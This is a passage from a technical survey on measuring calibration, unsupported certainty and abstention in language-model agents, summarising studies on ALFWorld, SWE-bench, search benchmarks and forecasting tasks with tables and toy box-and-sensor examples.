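| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were most overconfident late in the task, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. In both Qwen models, pooling the steps mixed this overconfidence with underconfidence at the start. The largest ECE at any one step didn't reliably reveal the late overconfidence either. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was 2.3 times the pooled ECE, but so few runs reach the later steps that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have a ratio of 2.2 from noise alone.

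The step-number baseline had a lower TC-ECE than the stated forecasts of every model, though for Qwen2.5-32B the difference could have been due to chance. In ALFWorld the baseline was also much better at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts and 0.77 against 0.29, which is worse than chance, for Llama's. The step number is informative there because successful runs finish early while failing ones continue towards the limit. In HotpotQA, where most runs are short, the baseline separated successes from failures no better than chance, and Gemini's forecasts did better.

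Correcting forecasts afterwards can give a useless forecaster an excellent calibration score. A correction fitted to all of Llama's checkpoints together reduced its TC-ECE from 0.650 to less than 0.001, but only by making every forecast nearly a constant 11%, the share of checkpoints that belonged to successful runs. This share is lower than the 32% success rate because failed runs last longer and contribute more checkpoints. For Qwen2.5-32B, a similar correction reduced the pooled error to 0.028 but left the late gap almost unchanged.

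In ALFWorld, the models were underconfident about single steps. At all 50 step numbers, Qwen3.5-9B underestimated the chance that its next step would be correct, even though it greatly overestimated its chance of finishing the task. Yet when it made its first mistake, typically about a third of the way through, its average confidence in that action was 0.86. In 60% of the runs with a mistake, it later got back to where it had been, but only 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the mistake.

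### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A second copy of the same model estimated the agent's probability of success. Before the work started, it could read the task and the existing code but not run anything. During the work it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the agent's steps, and afterwards it saw the finished code. In a final condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

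| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After completion | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After completion, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The estimates fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount for tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last of these checkpoints, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Its lower estimates were better calibrated but no better at distinguishing the tasks that would succeed from those that would fail. The finished code then brought its estimates back up.

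These falling estimates seem to conflict with the late overconfidence that Lin and colleagues found. The choice of checkpoints may partly explain the difference. Every run passes the point where 75% of its steps are complete, so Kaddour and colleagues' measurements there included both easy and hard tasks. By step 45 of 50, mostly hard tasks remain.

More information didn't clearly help the models judge their work. AUROCs were 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 after it. The earlier estimates were slightly better for all three models, but with 100 tasks none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and warned that it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the code, it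 raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad code (by 11 and 12 points). Its ECE was 0.30 after the bug search, compared with 0.01 after Platt scaling, the standard correction based on past success rates. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad code than for good, which suggests that the search found real problems, though the differences could be due to chance. Before the work, all three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but they were right in only 13% of those. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact gaps may no longer hold.

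### Training an agent to predict failure

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast after every action in ALFWorld how likely it was to complete the task. The model attempted each task six times, and a Brier-based reward compared each forecast with the final result of that attempt. The table gives the range across four variants of the reward.

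| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Average confidence, all steps | 0.475 | 0.082–0.163 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| AUROC within the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that failure is common. The model completed about 20% of tasks, but failed attempts took more steps, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Forecasting a constant chance of success of about 5% at every step would have given an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained models.

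The better AUROC shows that the model also learned something about individual cases. A control model trained only to write its confidence in the right format reached an AUROC of 0.708. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But the improvement was in recognising which tasks the model would fail. Hathidara found no detectable gain when comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, though only 7 to 13 tasks allowed a direct comparison before and after training. The forecasts can therefore help a user decide which tasks to give the agent, but they are little help in deciding whether to stop an attempt and start again.

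In TextWorld, a collection of text-based games, the forecasts got better at separating attempts at the same task. The within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but it did not rise over the whole attempt. Hathidara could not establish whether the calibration reward caused the early gain.

### When the agent or its environment changes

Calibration measured during training can be out of date by the time training ends. With one of Hathidara's rewards, the model's average confidence fell from 0.71 to about 0.15 over 120 rounds of training, so an average over all the rounds would describe neither the original model nor the final one. The simplest remedy is to save copies of the agent at several stages and test each one without further training.

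An apparent improvement in calibration can reflect an improvement in skill. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked a model to predict, before it received any feedback, whether each of its answers was correct. On science questions, 75% of the answers it expected to be correct were wrong at the start of ordinary training, and 34% at the end. A model that always predicted success would show the same fall if its accuracy rose from 25% to 66%. When Zhang and colleagues gave double weight to attempts where the prediction was wrong, the final figure was 24%, against 33% for a control with random weights. On tool-use problems, the advantage over the control was only about three points. Overconfident failures were the main error in single-answer tasks, while underconfident successes were more common in a task with several turns. A correction that only lowers confidence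 could therefore worsen calibration on multi-turn tasks.

Agents that don't use language can recalibrate as they learn. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) adds a step after each round of experience, in which the agent sets aside some of the new data, checks how often its predictions came true, and fits a correction. The agent repeats the correction because its behaviour keeps changing as it learns, which leads it into new situations. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the corrected agent needed half as much data as the previous leading method. In a simulation of a supermarket's stock, correcting the demand forecasts reduced the total of wasted and missing items from 20,506 to 16,793, with shortages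 falling by almost half even though waste more than doubled.

Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the correct average value for a given way of behaving. This doesn't guarantee good decisions, since a calibrated model can fail to separate good options from bad ones. They also acknowledge that an uncalibrated model may lead to good choices if it ranks the actions correctly.

An agent in a changing environment has to compromise between updating its confidence quickly and keeping it stable. Suppose the sensor's accuracy drops from 80% to 60% after 100 boxes. An agent that reads each box once and sets its confidence to its success rate so far will still state about 0.70 after another 100 boxes, which is 10 points too high. If it uses only the last 50 results, it will state about 0.60, but chance alone will often move that figure by 7 points.

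In the robot experiments, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested their predictors both on the tasks used to train them and on unseen ones, which gives some indication of how forecasts fare in new conditions. With their new training method, the design described above had a worse Brier score on unseen tasks in all six settings. On the real robot arm, for example, the score rose from 0.150 to 0.215. They averaged over 21 random divisions of the tasks, so the unseen ones were probably no harder overall. The Brier score alone doesn't show how much of the deterioration was miscalibration and how much was lost resolution.

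## Unsupported certainty

Calibration measures average over many claims, so they can't identify individual cases where an agent claimed more than it knew. An unsupported-certainty event occurs when an agent commits to a claim, or states high confidence in it, and its evidence record doesn't justify this, whether or not the claim is true. This definition isn't standardized, and each of the studies below uses a variant of it.

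### Defining the event

Before counting events, an evaluator has to decide what counts as certainty and what counts as enough evidence. For the boxes, a threshold of 0.90 can serve for both. An event then occurs when

stated confidence ≥ 0.90 and evidence-based posterior < 0.90

A definite statement without a number, such as "the ball is red", counts as certainty. So does submitting an answer when the agent could have kept looking.

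| Readings | Agent's report | Posterior for that colour | Event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "red, 0.50" | 0.50 | No |
| None | "certainly red" | 0.50 | Yes |
| One "red" | "red, 0.80" | 0.80 | No |
| One "red" | "red, 0.95" | 0.80 | Yes |
| Two "red" | "red, 0.94" | 0.94 | No |
| Two "red" | "certainly blue" | 0.06 | Yes |

An agent that reports "red, 0.95" after one reading will be right four times in five, but every such report counts as an event. An agent can also be wrong without an event, for example when it reports "red, 0.94" after two "red" readings and the ball is blue.

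An agent can produce events of unsupported certainty even when it is underconfident on average. Suppose it has three agreeing readings for each of 90 boxes and states 0.90, although the posterior is 0.98. For another ten boxes it has no readings and states 0.95. Its average confidence is 90.5% and it will be right about 94% of the time, so it is slightly underconfident overall, but each of the ten boxes without readings still counts as an event. High confidence is also a poor guide to support in practice. In *Knowledization* (2026), only 477 of 1,200 high-confidence predictions met the requirements for support.

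Hallucination usually refers to content that is false or that a model has made up, so it differs from unsupported certainty. An agent that calls an unreadable box "certainly red" may be right, even though its certainty is unsupported. An agent that makes up a detail but presents it as a guess has hallucinated without claiming certainty.

Some measures with similar names don't test whether evidence supports an agent's certainty. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) runs the same task several times and compares the model's internal states at a fixed step. If the states are very similar, the model has settled on one interpretation. But a good agent with two agreeing sensor readings should settle on the same interpretation every time, so similarity alone doesn't show whether an agent settled too soon.

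### Trying every value of a missing fact

When the evidence contains no noise and one known fact is missing, an evaluator can test whether an answer is supported without calculating probabilities. Bronder built tasks of this kind. In one family, the model sees a table of five candidates and must either name the only one that meets every requirement or report that the table doesn't establish an answer.

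In one case, Lucas had a "yes" in all three required fields. Emma had two, and her third value was missing. The instructions stated that a missing value means "unknown", not "false", and the model could look up the value with a single call. Bronder's program tries each legal value in the missing field and works out the correct answer for each. If Emma's value is "no", only Lucas qualifies. If it is "yes", both qualify, and the correct answer is "not established". Because the correct answer depends on a value that the model hasn't seen, any definite answer is unsupported.

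The model answered "Lucas". In its reasoning, it wrote that Emma would also qualify if her value were "yes", but it then excluded her because it could not confirm the value.

The test uses only what the model saw and what it answered, so the evaluator doesn't have to know the hidden value. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gives a more general version. The evaluator lists every state of the world that could have produced the agent's observations. A claim is established if it is true in all of them, refuted if it is false in all of them, and open otherwise. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel "my reservation" and a search finds two under that name. The search result refutes the assumption that only one reservation fits, so the agent has to find out which one the user means.

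Both versions are too strict for noisy evidence. After ten "red" readings the odds on a red ball are about a million to one, but a blue ball is still possible, so "red" would count as unsupported. In that case the evaluator needs a posterior and a threshold.

The test also depends on what a gap in the record means. Treating Emma's missing value as "no" would have been correct if the instructions had said that a blank meant "no". A name missing from a guest list shows that the person is not invited if the list is complete, but shows very little if it is partial. *ClosureBench* (2026) presents the same facts under three assumptions about completeness and reports how often a model gets all three versions right. Two fixed strategies scored 70% and 90% on single questions but never got all three versions of a core scenario right. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested three models with simple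 prompts. All three drew negative conclusions from incomplete information more often than they failed to draw them from complete information. An evaluator who doesn't state what a gap means may therefore count a model's reasonable assumption as unsupported certainty.

### One count, several rates

Bronder ran 256 prompts twice each on Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model looked up the missing value in 469 of the 512 first responses and answered without looking it up in 39. The other four reached the length limit. By the test above, 33 of the 39 answers were unsupported, which is 85% of the answers given without a lookup but only 6% of all first responses.

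| Denominator | Events | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All first responses | 33 of 512 | 6.4% |
| Prompts with at least one event | 31 of 256 | 12.1% |
| Answers without a lookup | 33 of 39 | 84.6% |

The first rate estimates how often a user who gives the model such a task will immediately get an unsupported answer. The last rate is more useful to someone who already has an answer and can see that the model didn't check. Comparing one model's 6.4% with another's 84.6% would be meaningless. The middle rate doesn't show that certain prompts reliably cause the fault, because 29 of the 31 prompts produced it in only one of their two runs.

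None of these rates estimates how often the fault occurs in ordinary use, because every task lacked a decisive value. If Bronder had added 512 tasks with complete information, the first rate would have halved without any change in the model's behaviour. The rates also exclude any mistakes the model might have made after looking up the value.

A second open model, Gemma 4, looked up the value in all 512 first responses and so had no events. Its event rate among answers without a lookup is undefined because it gave no such answers. The result doesn't show whether Gemma detected that a value was missing or uses a tool whenever it has one. Tasks with complete information would distinguish the two.

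### Supplying the missing evidence

Bronder then rebuilt the exact conversation behind each of the 33 events and continued it in three ways, each time giving the model a reply to a lookup it had not made. The three replies were identical except for one character, a code for the missing value. One code ruled out the model's answer, another supported it, and the third gave no value.

| Reply | Result |
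|---|---|
| Evidence against the answer | Model withdrew 33 of 33 |
| Evidence for the answer | Model kept 33 of 33 |
| No value | Model kept 33 of 33 |

The reply without a value is the important control. Without it, it would be unclear whether the model withdrew its answers merely because another message suggested something was wrong. The codes also changed meaning from prompt to prompt, so the model couldn't have succeeded by always withdrawing after a particular letter.

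In a separate experiment, a program looked up the missing value whenever the model gave an unsupported answer, which happened in 21 of 64 cases. Eleven of those answers were right by accident. Given the looked-up values, the model kept those 11 answers and corrected the other ten. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64 and supported ones from 43 to 64, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed about half of the improvement.

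These results suggest that the events occurred because the model failed to check, not because it was unable to use evidence. But they come from one model and two artificial kinds of task, with a value that settled the question completely. Bronder tested whether the model would withdraw a definite answer, but not whether it would give one after wrongly reporting that nothing was established.

### Answers before the evidence is sufficient

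An evaluator who can compute the exact posterior can apply the test at every turn of a longer task. Sin and colleagues classify an answer as premature if the most likely answer has a posterior below 0.95 when the agent responds. The exact threshold hardly matters in many of their tasks. In the cups example from the first section, the posterior jumps from 0.50 to 1 when the agent lifts one of the last two cups.

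Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB) also uses the posterior for training. A program that has access to the posterior, but not the hidden answer, rates the agent's possible actions. When two cups remain, lifting either gets a reward of about 0 and naming one gets −7.42, even if the guess is correct. An unnecessary extra step gets only a small time penalty, so the agent mainly learns not to answer too early.

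Sin and colleagues trained three small vision-language models on HiddenGames, a set of puzzles and household-style tasks. They tested the models on new games from this set and on two unfamiliar sets, Pro-Worlds and RoboQuest. In Pro-Worlds, the agent explores a large picture through a small window, and in RoboQuest it searches simulated kitchens. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so the evidence there counts as sufficient once the agent has seen everything on a list of requirements.

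| Task set | Answered with sufficient evidence, untrained | After RLVB |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 8% | 51% |
| Pro-Worlds | 0.4% | 12% |
| RoboQuest | 36% | 74% |

RLVB also reduced how often the agents answered while the evidence was insufficient and their own written list still named several possible answers. They answered on 0.1 to 2.2% of such turns, down from the 3 to 68% mentioned in the first section. The main change was that the agents now acted on their lists, which did not become consistently more accurate.

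For Qwen3-VL-4B, the results of all three task sets together show how support and truth come apart.

| How the attempt ended | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | RLVB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sufficient evidence | 11.0% | 9.3% | 36.1% |
| Right, too early | 11.5% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| Wrong, too early | 74.8% | 77.1% | 32.4% |
| Wrong, sufficient evidence | 1.7% | 1.5% | 14.1% |
| No answer | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

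About half of the untrained model's correct answers were premature, compared with less than a fifth after RLVB. Ordinary training on correct answers didn't reduce premature answers, as one would expect from a reward that gives full credit for a lucky guess. However, after RLVB the model failed to answer in nearly a tenth of its attempts.

Wrong answers with sufficient evidence also became much more common. Sin and colleagues trace most of them to tasks where the agent had misread an image that settled the question. They don't count these answers as premature, but the answers are still cases of unsupported certainty, like "certainly blue" after two "red" readings. Together, these and the premature answers made up 88% of attempts before training and about 55% after. That is a large improvement, but smaller than the fall in premature answers alone, from 86% to 40%.

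The choice between counting turns and counting attempts also matters here. Suppose one agent guesses on its first turn, and another explores for nine turns, learns nothing and guesses on the tenth. The first guesses on 100% of its turns and the second on 10%, but both end every attempt with an unsupported answer. A rate per turn therefore makes an agent look better if it explores longer before guessing. This helps explain how the trained agents could commit on at most 2.2% of the turns described above, while 84 to 90% of their answers in Pro-Worlds still came too early.

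### Evidence grades and human judgement

Web searches have no exact posterior, so Shao and colleagues rely on judges in their benchmark, SeekBench. It grades a search result as good if it is both clear and sufficient, partial if it is clear but insufficient or sufficient but unclear, and poor if it is neither.

For each attempt, SeekBench's calibration error for the decision to answer is

error = Σ (share of turns with grade k) × |share of those turns with an answer − target|

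where the target is 1 for good evidence and 0 for partial or poor evidence. If an agent has poor evidence on all four turns and answers on the fourth, it answers on a quarter of its poor turns, and the error is 0.25. Another agent has poor evidence on its first turn and good evidence on the next three, but answers only on the last. Its error is 0.75 × |1/3 − 1| = 0.50. The agent with the unsupported answer gets the better score, because the other agent checked its evidence twice more than necessary.

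The averages hide a similar trade-off.

| Agents | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but never answered | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Shown examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

Training almost halved the share of attempts with an unsupported answer but hardly changed the combined calibration error. That share, in the first column, is therefore much closer to a count of unsupported-certainty events than the combined error is. Search-R1, one of the trained agents, had the lowest rate of unsupported answers, at 22.6%, but its calibration error of 0.319 was higher than that of the trained agents as a group.

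These figures depend on accurate grading. Three experts labelled 190 attempts and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then graded the 28,493 attempts in the main study. Its kappa with the experts was 0.73.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that the grades measure support for the final answer. The model is told to judge whether a search result seems to answer the search query, not whether everything the agent has found so far answers the user's question. When a question requires several facts, a result can be graded "good" for supplying one of them while the others are still missing. The trained agents were right in only 31.6% of their answers with good evidence, compared with 8.4% of those without supporting evidence. The grades evidently capture something relevant, but the posterior probability that an answer with "good" evidence is right is far below 0.95.

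### Fabricated evidence

An agent may also treat a question as answerable because it has a lot of data, even if the data can't settle the question. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counts giving a probability as commitment.

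| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Question only | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| Full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| Full panel for something else | 3.5% |

Commitment rose by 48 percentage points between the first condition and the full panel, but the average distance of the stated probabilities from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. An evaluator who looked only at the probabilities would have seen little change.

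In a second experiment, Aggarwal replaced real figures with figures for the same asset from an earlier date. Commitment was 24.5% with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data, 38.3% when the technical indicators came from the wrong date and 36.8% when all the market figures did. Aggarwal concludes that the models responded to the form of the evidence instead of its content, but the experiment doesn't quite show this, because the models had no way to detect the false figures. Even a model that studied them carefully would have treated them like real ones. The models' fault was that they became more willing to answer when given a full panel, real or misdated, although neither kind could predict the price.

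The models behind these averages also differed widely. Most of the effect came from three Claude models, whose commitment rate rose from 1.4% on the short panel to 40.3% on both the real and the fully false panels. Four of the other models never committed, and three nearly always did. Rates for individual models were also unstable. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 45.8% of the full panels in this experiment but on none in a later set of questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather.

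Whether these commitments are unsupported-certainty events depends on the definition. A model that answers "higher, 55%" has expressed considerable doubt. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count, the 54.0% falls to 7.5%, and a threshold of 0.90 could only lower it further. Most of the commitments are therefore better described as forecasts that the models had no good reason to make than as certainty in the strict sense. The commitments' probabilities had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 for always saying 50%. An unusual period in the market may have contributed, since the models tended to make the same calls on the same 40 cases.

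The models seemed able to recognise unanswerable questions. When Aggarwal told them to decide first whether the question was answerable, they classified 90% of the full-panel cases as unpredictable, and overall commitment fell to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough lowered it only to 47.6%.

Training can have the same effect. Aggarwal trained a small model on 540 artificial examples, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model then committed to an answer on none of the 40 share-price questions but still answered questions that the data could settle. But when the required format left no room for reasoning, many versions stopped distinguishing reliably between the two kinds of question. One version, trained on a slightly smaller set, gave a probability for all 48 unpredictable cryptocurrency and weather questions that came with a full panel.

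### Hard cases

The definition is hardest to apply when an agent's support comes from outside its own observations. Suppose an agent knows from training that a factory puts red balls in 95% of its boxes. If it says "red, 0.95" about an unreadable box, the prior alone justifies its confidence, so this is not an event of unsupported certainty. An evaluator who assumes a prior of 0.50 would count it as one. Shao and colleagues avoid the problem by removing questions that agents could answer correctly without searching. This is sensible, but it limits their results to questions where the evidence has to come from the search. In other tests, the evaluator should state in advance which background knowledge counts.

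Testimony can be treated like a sensor reading if its reliability is known. If a colleague who is right 90% of the time says that the ball in an unreadable box is red, the posterior is 0.90, just enough for a definite answer. A second colleague who only repeats the first adds no evidence. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) uses a simpler rule based on the source of a claim. At its highest confidence level, the system asserts claims it has retrieved but still hedges claims it has inferred or been told. This protects against a confident user who is wrong, but it can make the system too cautious about an expert and too trusting of a bad document. If the agent had good reason to trust testimony that later proves false, its earlier claim doesn't count as a case of unsupported certainty.

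Forced choices are a problem for any measure that treats an answer as a sign of certainty. In Pro-Worlds, the agent can only answer once it has used its 35 moves, so a guess at that point doesn't show that it considers the question settled. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from medical questions, and five leading models still chose an answer in 55 to 81% of cases on one question set. A model might choose the least bad option without believing it. The open-ended results are stronger evidence because the models could reply however they liked. On 191 questions that physicians had written to be difficult, the models gave inappropriate answers 78% of the time on average. If an agent has no way to decline, the evaluator should judge its stated confidence and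 ignore its choice.

The number of unsupported certainty events depends on the support threshold. If an agent says "certainly red" after a single reading of each box, every box counts as an event at a support threshold of 0.90, and none does at 0.75. The support threshold must not exceed the certainty threshold. If 0.90 counts as certainty but support requires 0.95, an ideal reasoner who correctly reports 0.94 after two "red" readings is counted as having unsupported certainty. Reporting the count at several thresholds shows how much it depends on the choice.

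Even with a well-chosen threshold, counting events does not measure how far confidence exceeds the evidence. An agent that states 0.89 for every unreadable box has no events at a threshold of 0.90, although it is 39 percentage points too confident each time. An evaluator can detect this by also reporting the average amount by which stated confidence exceeds the posterior.

How certain an agent should be before it acts depends on what happens if it is wrong. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* lets an agent that is unsure which reservation to cancel go ahead if it tells the user about its doubt while the cancellation can still be undone. If the cancellation is final, the agent must first look at the reservations or ask the user.

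## Accuracy on unknown states

Unknown-state accuracy is the share of unknown states on which the agent says "unknown". Evaluators should report it with known-state accuracy, the share of settled questions that the agent answers correctly, because an agent can easily raise either figure while lowering the other. An agent that never commits to an answer avoids unsupported certainty altogether, so evaluators also need to measure excessive caution.

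### Known and unknown boxes

Suppose the sensor has read 60 boxes twice, with the same result both times, and another 20 boxes once. It cannot read the remaining 20. At a threshold of 0.90, the first 60 boxes are known states and the other 40 are unknown states. An agent responds as follows.

| State | Response | Outcome | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Right colour | Right answer | 51 |
| Known | Wrong colour | Wrong answer | 3 |
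| Known | "Unknown" | Needless abstention | 6 |
| Unknown | "Unknown" | Correct abstention | 28 |
| Unknown | Either colour | Unsupported answer | 12 |

The agent's accuracy is 51/60 = 85% on known states and 28/40 = 70% on unknown ones. Three of its nine wrong answers on known states matched the readings and were wrong through bad luck. Even an ideal reasoner would score only about 94% on these states. An evaluator who wants to remove luck can accept any answer that matches the readings, which raises the agent's score on known states to 54/60 = 90%.

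The 12 unsupported answers count equally, whether or not they are true, but some are worse than others. Suppose ten of them concern boxes with one reading and two concern unreadable boxes. If the agent names the colour after one reading, it has an 80% chance of being right. Reporting the two groups separately shows that the agent says "unknown" for 90% of the unreadable boxes and 50% of the boxes with one reading.

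The share of all responses that are correct is a weighted average of the two accuracies:

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.79

This figure depends on the mix of questions. If 90 of the 100 boxes were unknown states, an agent that always said "unknown" would score 90%. Giving each kind of state a weight of one half removes the problem, and the result is called balanced accuracy:

0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.775

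| Agent | Known states | Unknown states | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "unknown" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Names a colour for every box | 94% | 0% | 47% |
| The agent above | 85% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Ideal reasoner | 94% | 100% | 97% |

An agent that says "unknown" at random scores between 47% and 50%, however often it does so. A score well above 50% therefore shows that the agent distinguishes the two kinds of state. Equal weights would suit few real tasks, because a needless "unknown" rarely does exactly as much harm as an unsupported answer.

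### Risk-coverage curves

If an agent gives a confidence with each answer, the evaluator can decide afterwards which answers to accept by setting a confidence cut-off. A risk-coverage curve shows the effect of every possible cut-off, from highest to lowest. It plots risk, the error rate among accepted answers, against coverage, the share of questions with an accepted answer. For an ideal reasoner and the 100 boxes, the curve has three points.

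| Accepted answers | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two agreeing readings | 60% | 5.9% |
| At least one reading | 80% | 9.4% |
| All boxes | 100% | 17.5% |

An agent with the same confidence in every answer would have an expected risk of 17.5% at any coverage, because the evaluator could only reject answers at random. The curve depends only on how the agent ranks its answers, so an agent that overstates every confidence has the same curve as a calibrated agent with the same ranking. Calibration matters when a user has to pick a cut-off without knowing the outcomes.

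Evaluators can use the curve where they can't compute a posterior, because they don't have to decide which states are unknown. For the same reason, the curve doesn't show whether the evidence supported any particular answer.

Yona and colleagues use a variant that shows how many correct answers a model must give up to reach a given error rate. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found for factual questions, a model would have to give up about 28% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

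### Kinds of unknown

A probability of 0.50 can describe four quite different situations, which call for different responses.

| Kind of unknown | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet observed | A readable box that the agent hasn't checked | "Unknown so far", then read the box if the answer is worth the effort |
| Unobservable in principle | A sealed box that no available sensor can read | "Unknown", with no further attempts |
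| Random | The colour that a fair machine will pick tomorrow | "50% red", because nobody can do better today |
| Known to others | An unreadable box that a colleague packed | "I don't know, but my colleague might", then ask |

A test that accepts the single word "unknown" in all four cases can't show whether the agent knows what to do next.

Researchers often use only two categories of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Many define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. Young, whose hidden-coin example appeared earlier, proves that this definition can contradict the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. He divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from a different source removes.

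The different source can be imperfect. If the agent could look at the hidden coin but misread it 20% of the time, Young's upper bound on the remaining uncertainty would shrink by a fifth each time it looked.

An observation can move a question from one category to another. Suppose the agent can read box A but not box B, and learns from a reliable source that the two balls have the same colour. The probability that B holds a red ball is still 0.50, but the agent can now learn the colour of B's ball by reading A. Whether a state is "unobservable" therefore depends on the agent's available actions and what it already knows, so evaluators should specify both.

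In reinforcement learning, "unknown state" can also mean a situation the agent never met in training, which is a separate idea. An agent trained on wooden boxes may meet a steel one for the first time and still have good evidence about the ball inside, if its sensor works through steel. Another agent may have met a thousand unreadable boxes and still be unable to name the colour of the ball in the next one. Novelty is a reason to doubt that old habits will work, and the right response may be to explore or proceed carefully, but novelty alone doesn't make "unknown" the correct answer.

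### Knowledge states with three values

Some planning agents record each fact as true, false or undecided instead of giving it a probability. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, designed such a system for robots that maintain a base on the Moon. In one mission, a power module has failed. The inventory lists a working spare, but the spare is unusable. The only working modules are in live equipment, and removing one would permanently damage its connector.

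The robot begins with a few trusted facts, such as the locations of equipment, and marks everything else as undecided. An inventory entry doesn't change this, because the inventory may be wrong. Only two kinds of event change a value:

1. When the robot senses a fact, it records what it observed.
2. After an action, the robot checks each intended effect. It records the effect as true if the sensors confirm it and false if they refute it. If the check is inconclusive, the fact becomes undecided, even if the robot had settled it before.

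Under the last rule, the robot can come to know less over time. This is reasonable because an action may have changed a fact that the robot had verified.

The robot may act on an assumption, such as that the spare is usable, if it can undo the action. Before an irreversible action, it must verify every condition. For example, it needs permission from Earth to remove a module from live equipment, and that permission stays undecided until a reply arrives.

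In 21,000 simulated trials with reliable observations, the new system never took a hazardous action, while a rule that always acted on assumptions did so in 7% of trials. With a rule that verified the conditions for every action, reversible or not, the median run took 1.50 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.10 times for the new system.

The safety result depends on each measurement being correct, so some errors would remain with a noisy sensor like the one in the boxes task. Using only three values also loses information, because probabilities of 0.80 and 0.50 both become "undecided". The two update rules don't draw conclusions from related facts, so in the example of the matching balls, they would leave B undecided even after the agent had settled the colour of A.

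### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Language models often guess when they should say "unknown". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace this to two stages of development. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from regular patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once.

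Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers compare models mainly by accuracy, which gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit at most.

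The usual remedy is to subtract c points for a wrong answer while still giving zero for abstaining. The expected score for an answer is then

p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero when p > c/(1 + c), so c/(1 + c) is the break-even confidence. For several penalties, the table compares an agent that names a colour for all 100 boxes with one that names a colour only for the 60 known boxes.

| Penalty c | Break-even confidence | Answers every box | Answers known boxes only |
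|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 82 | 56 |
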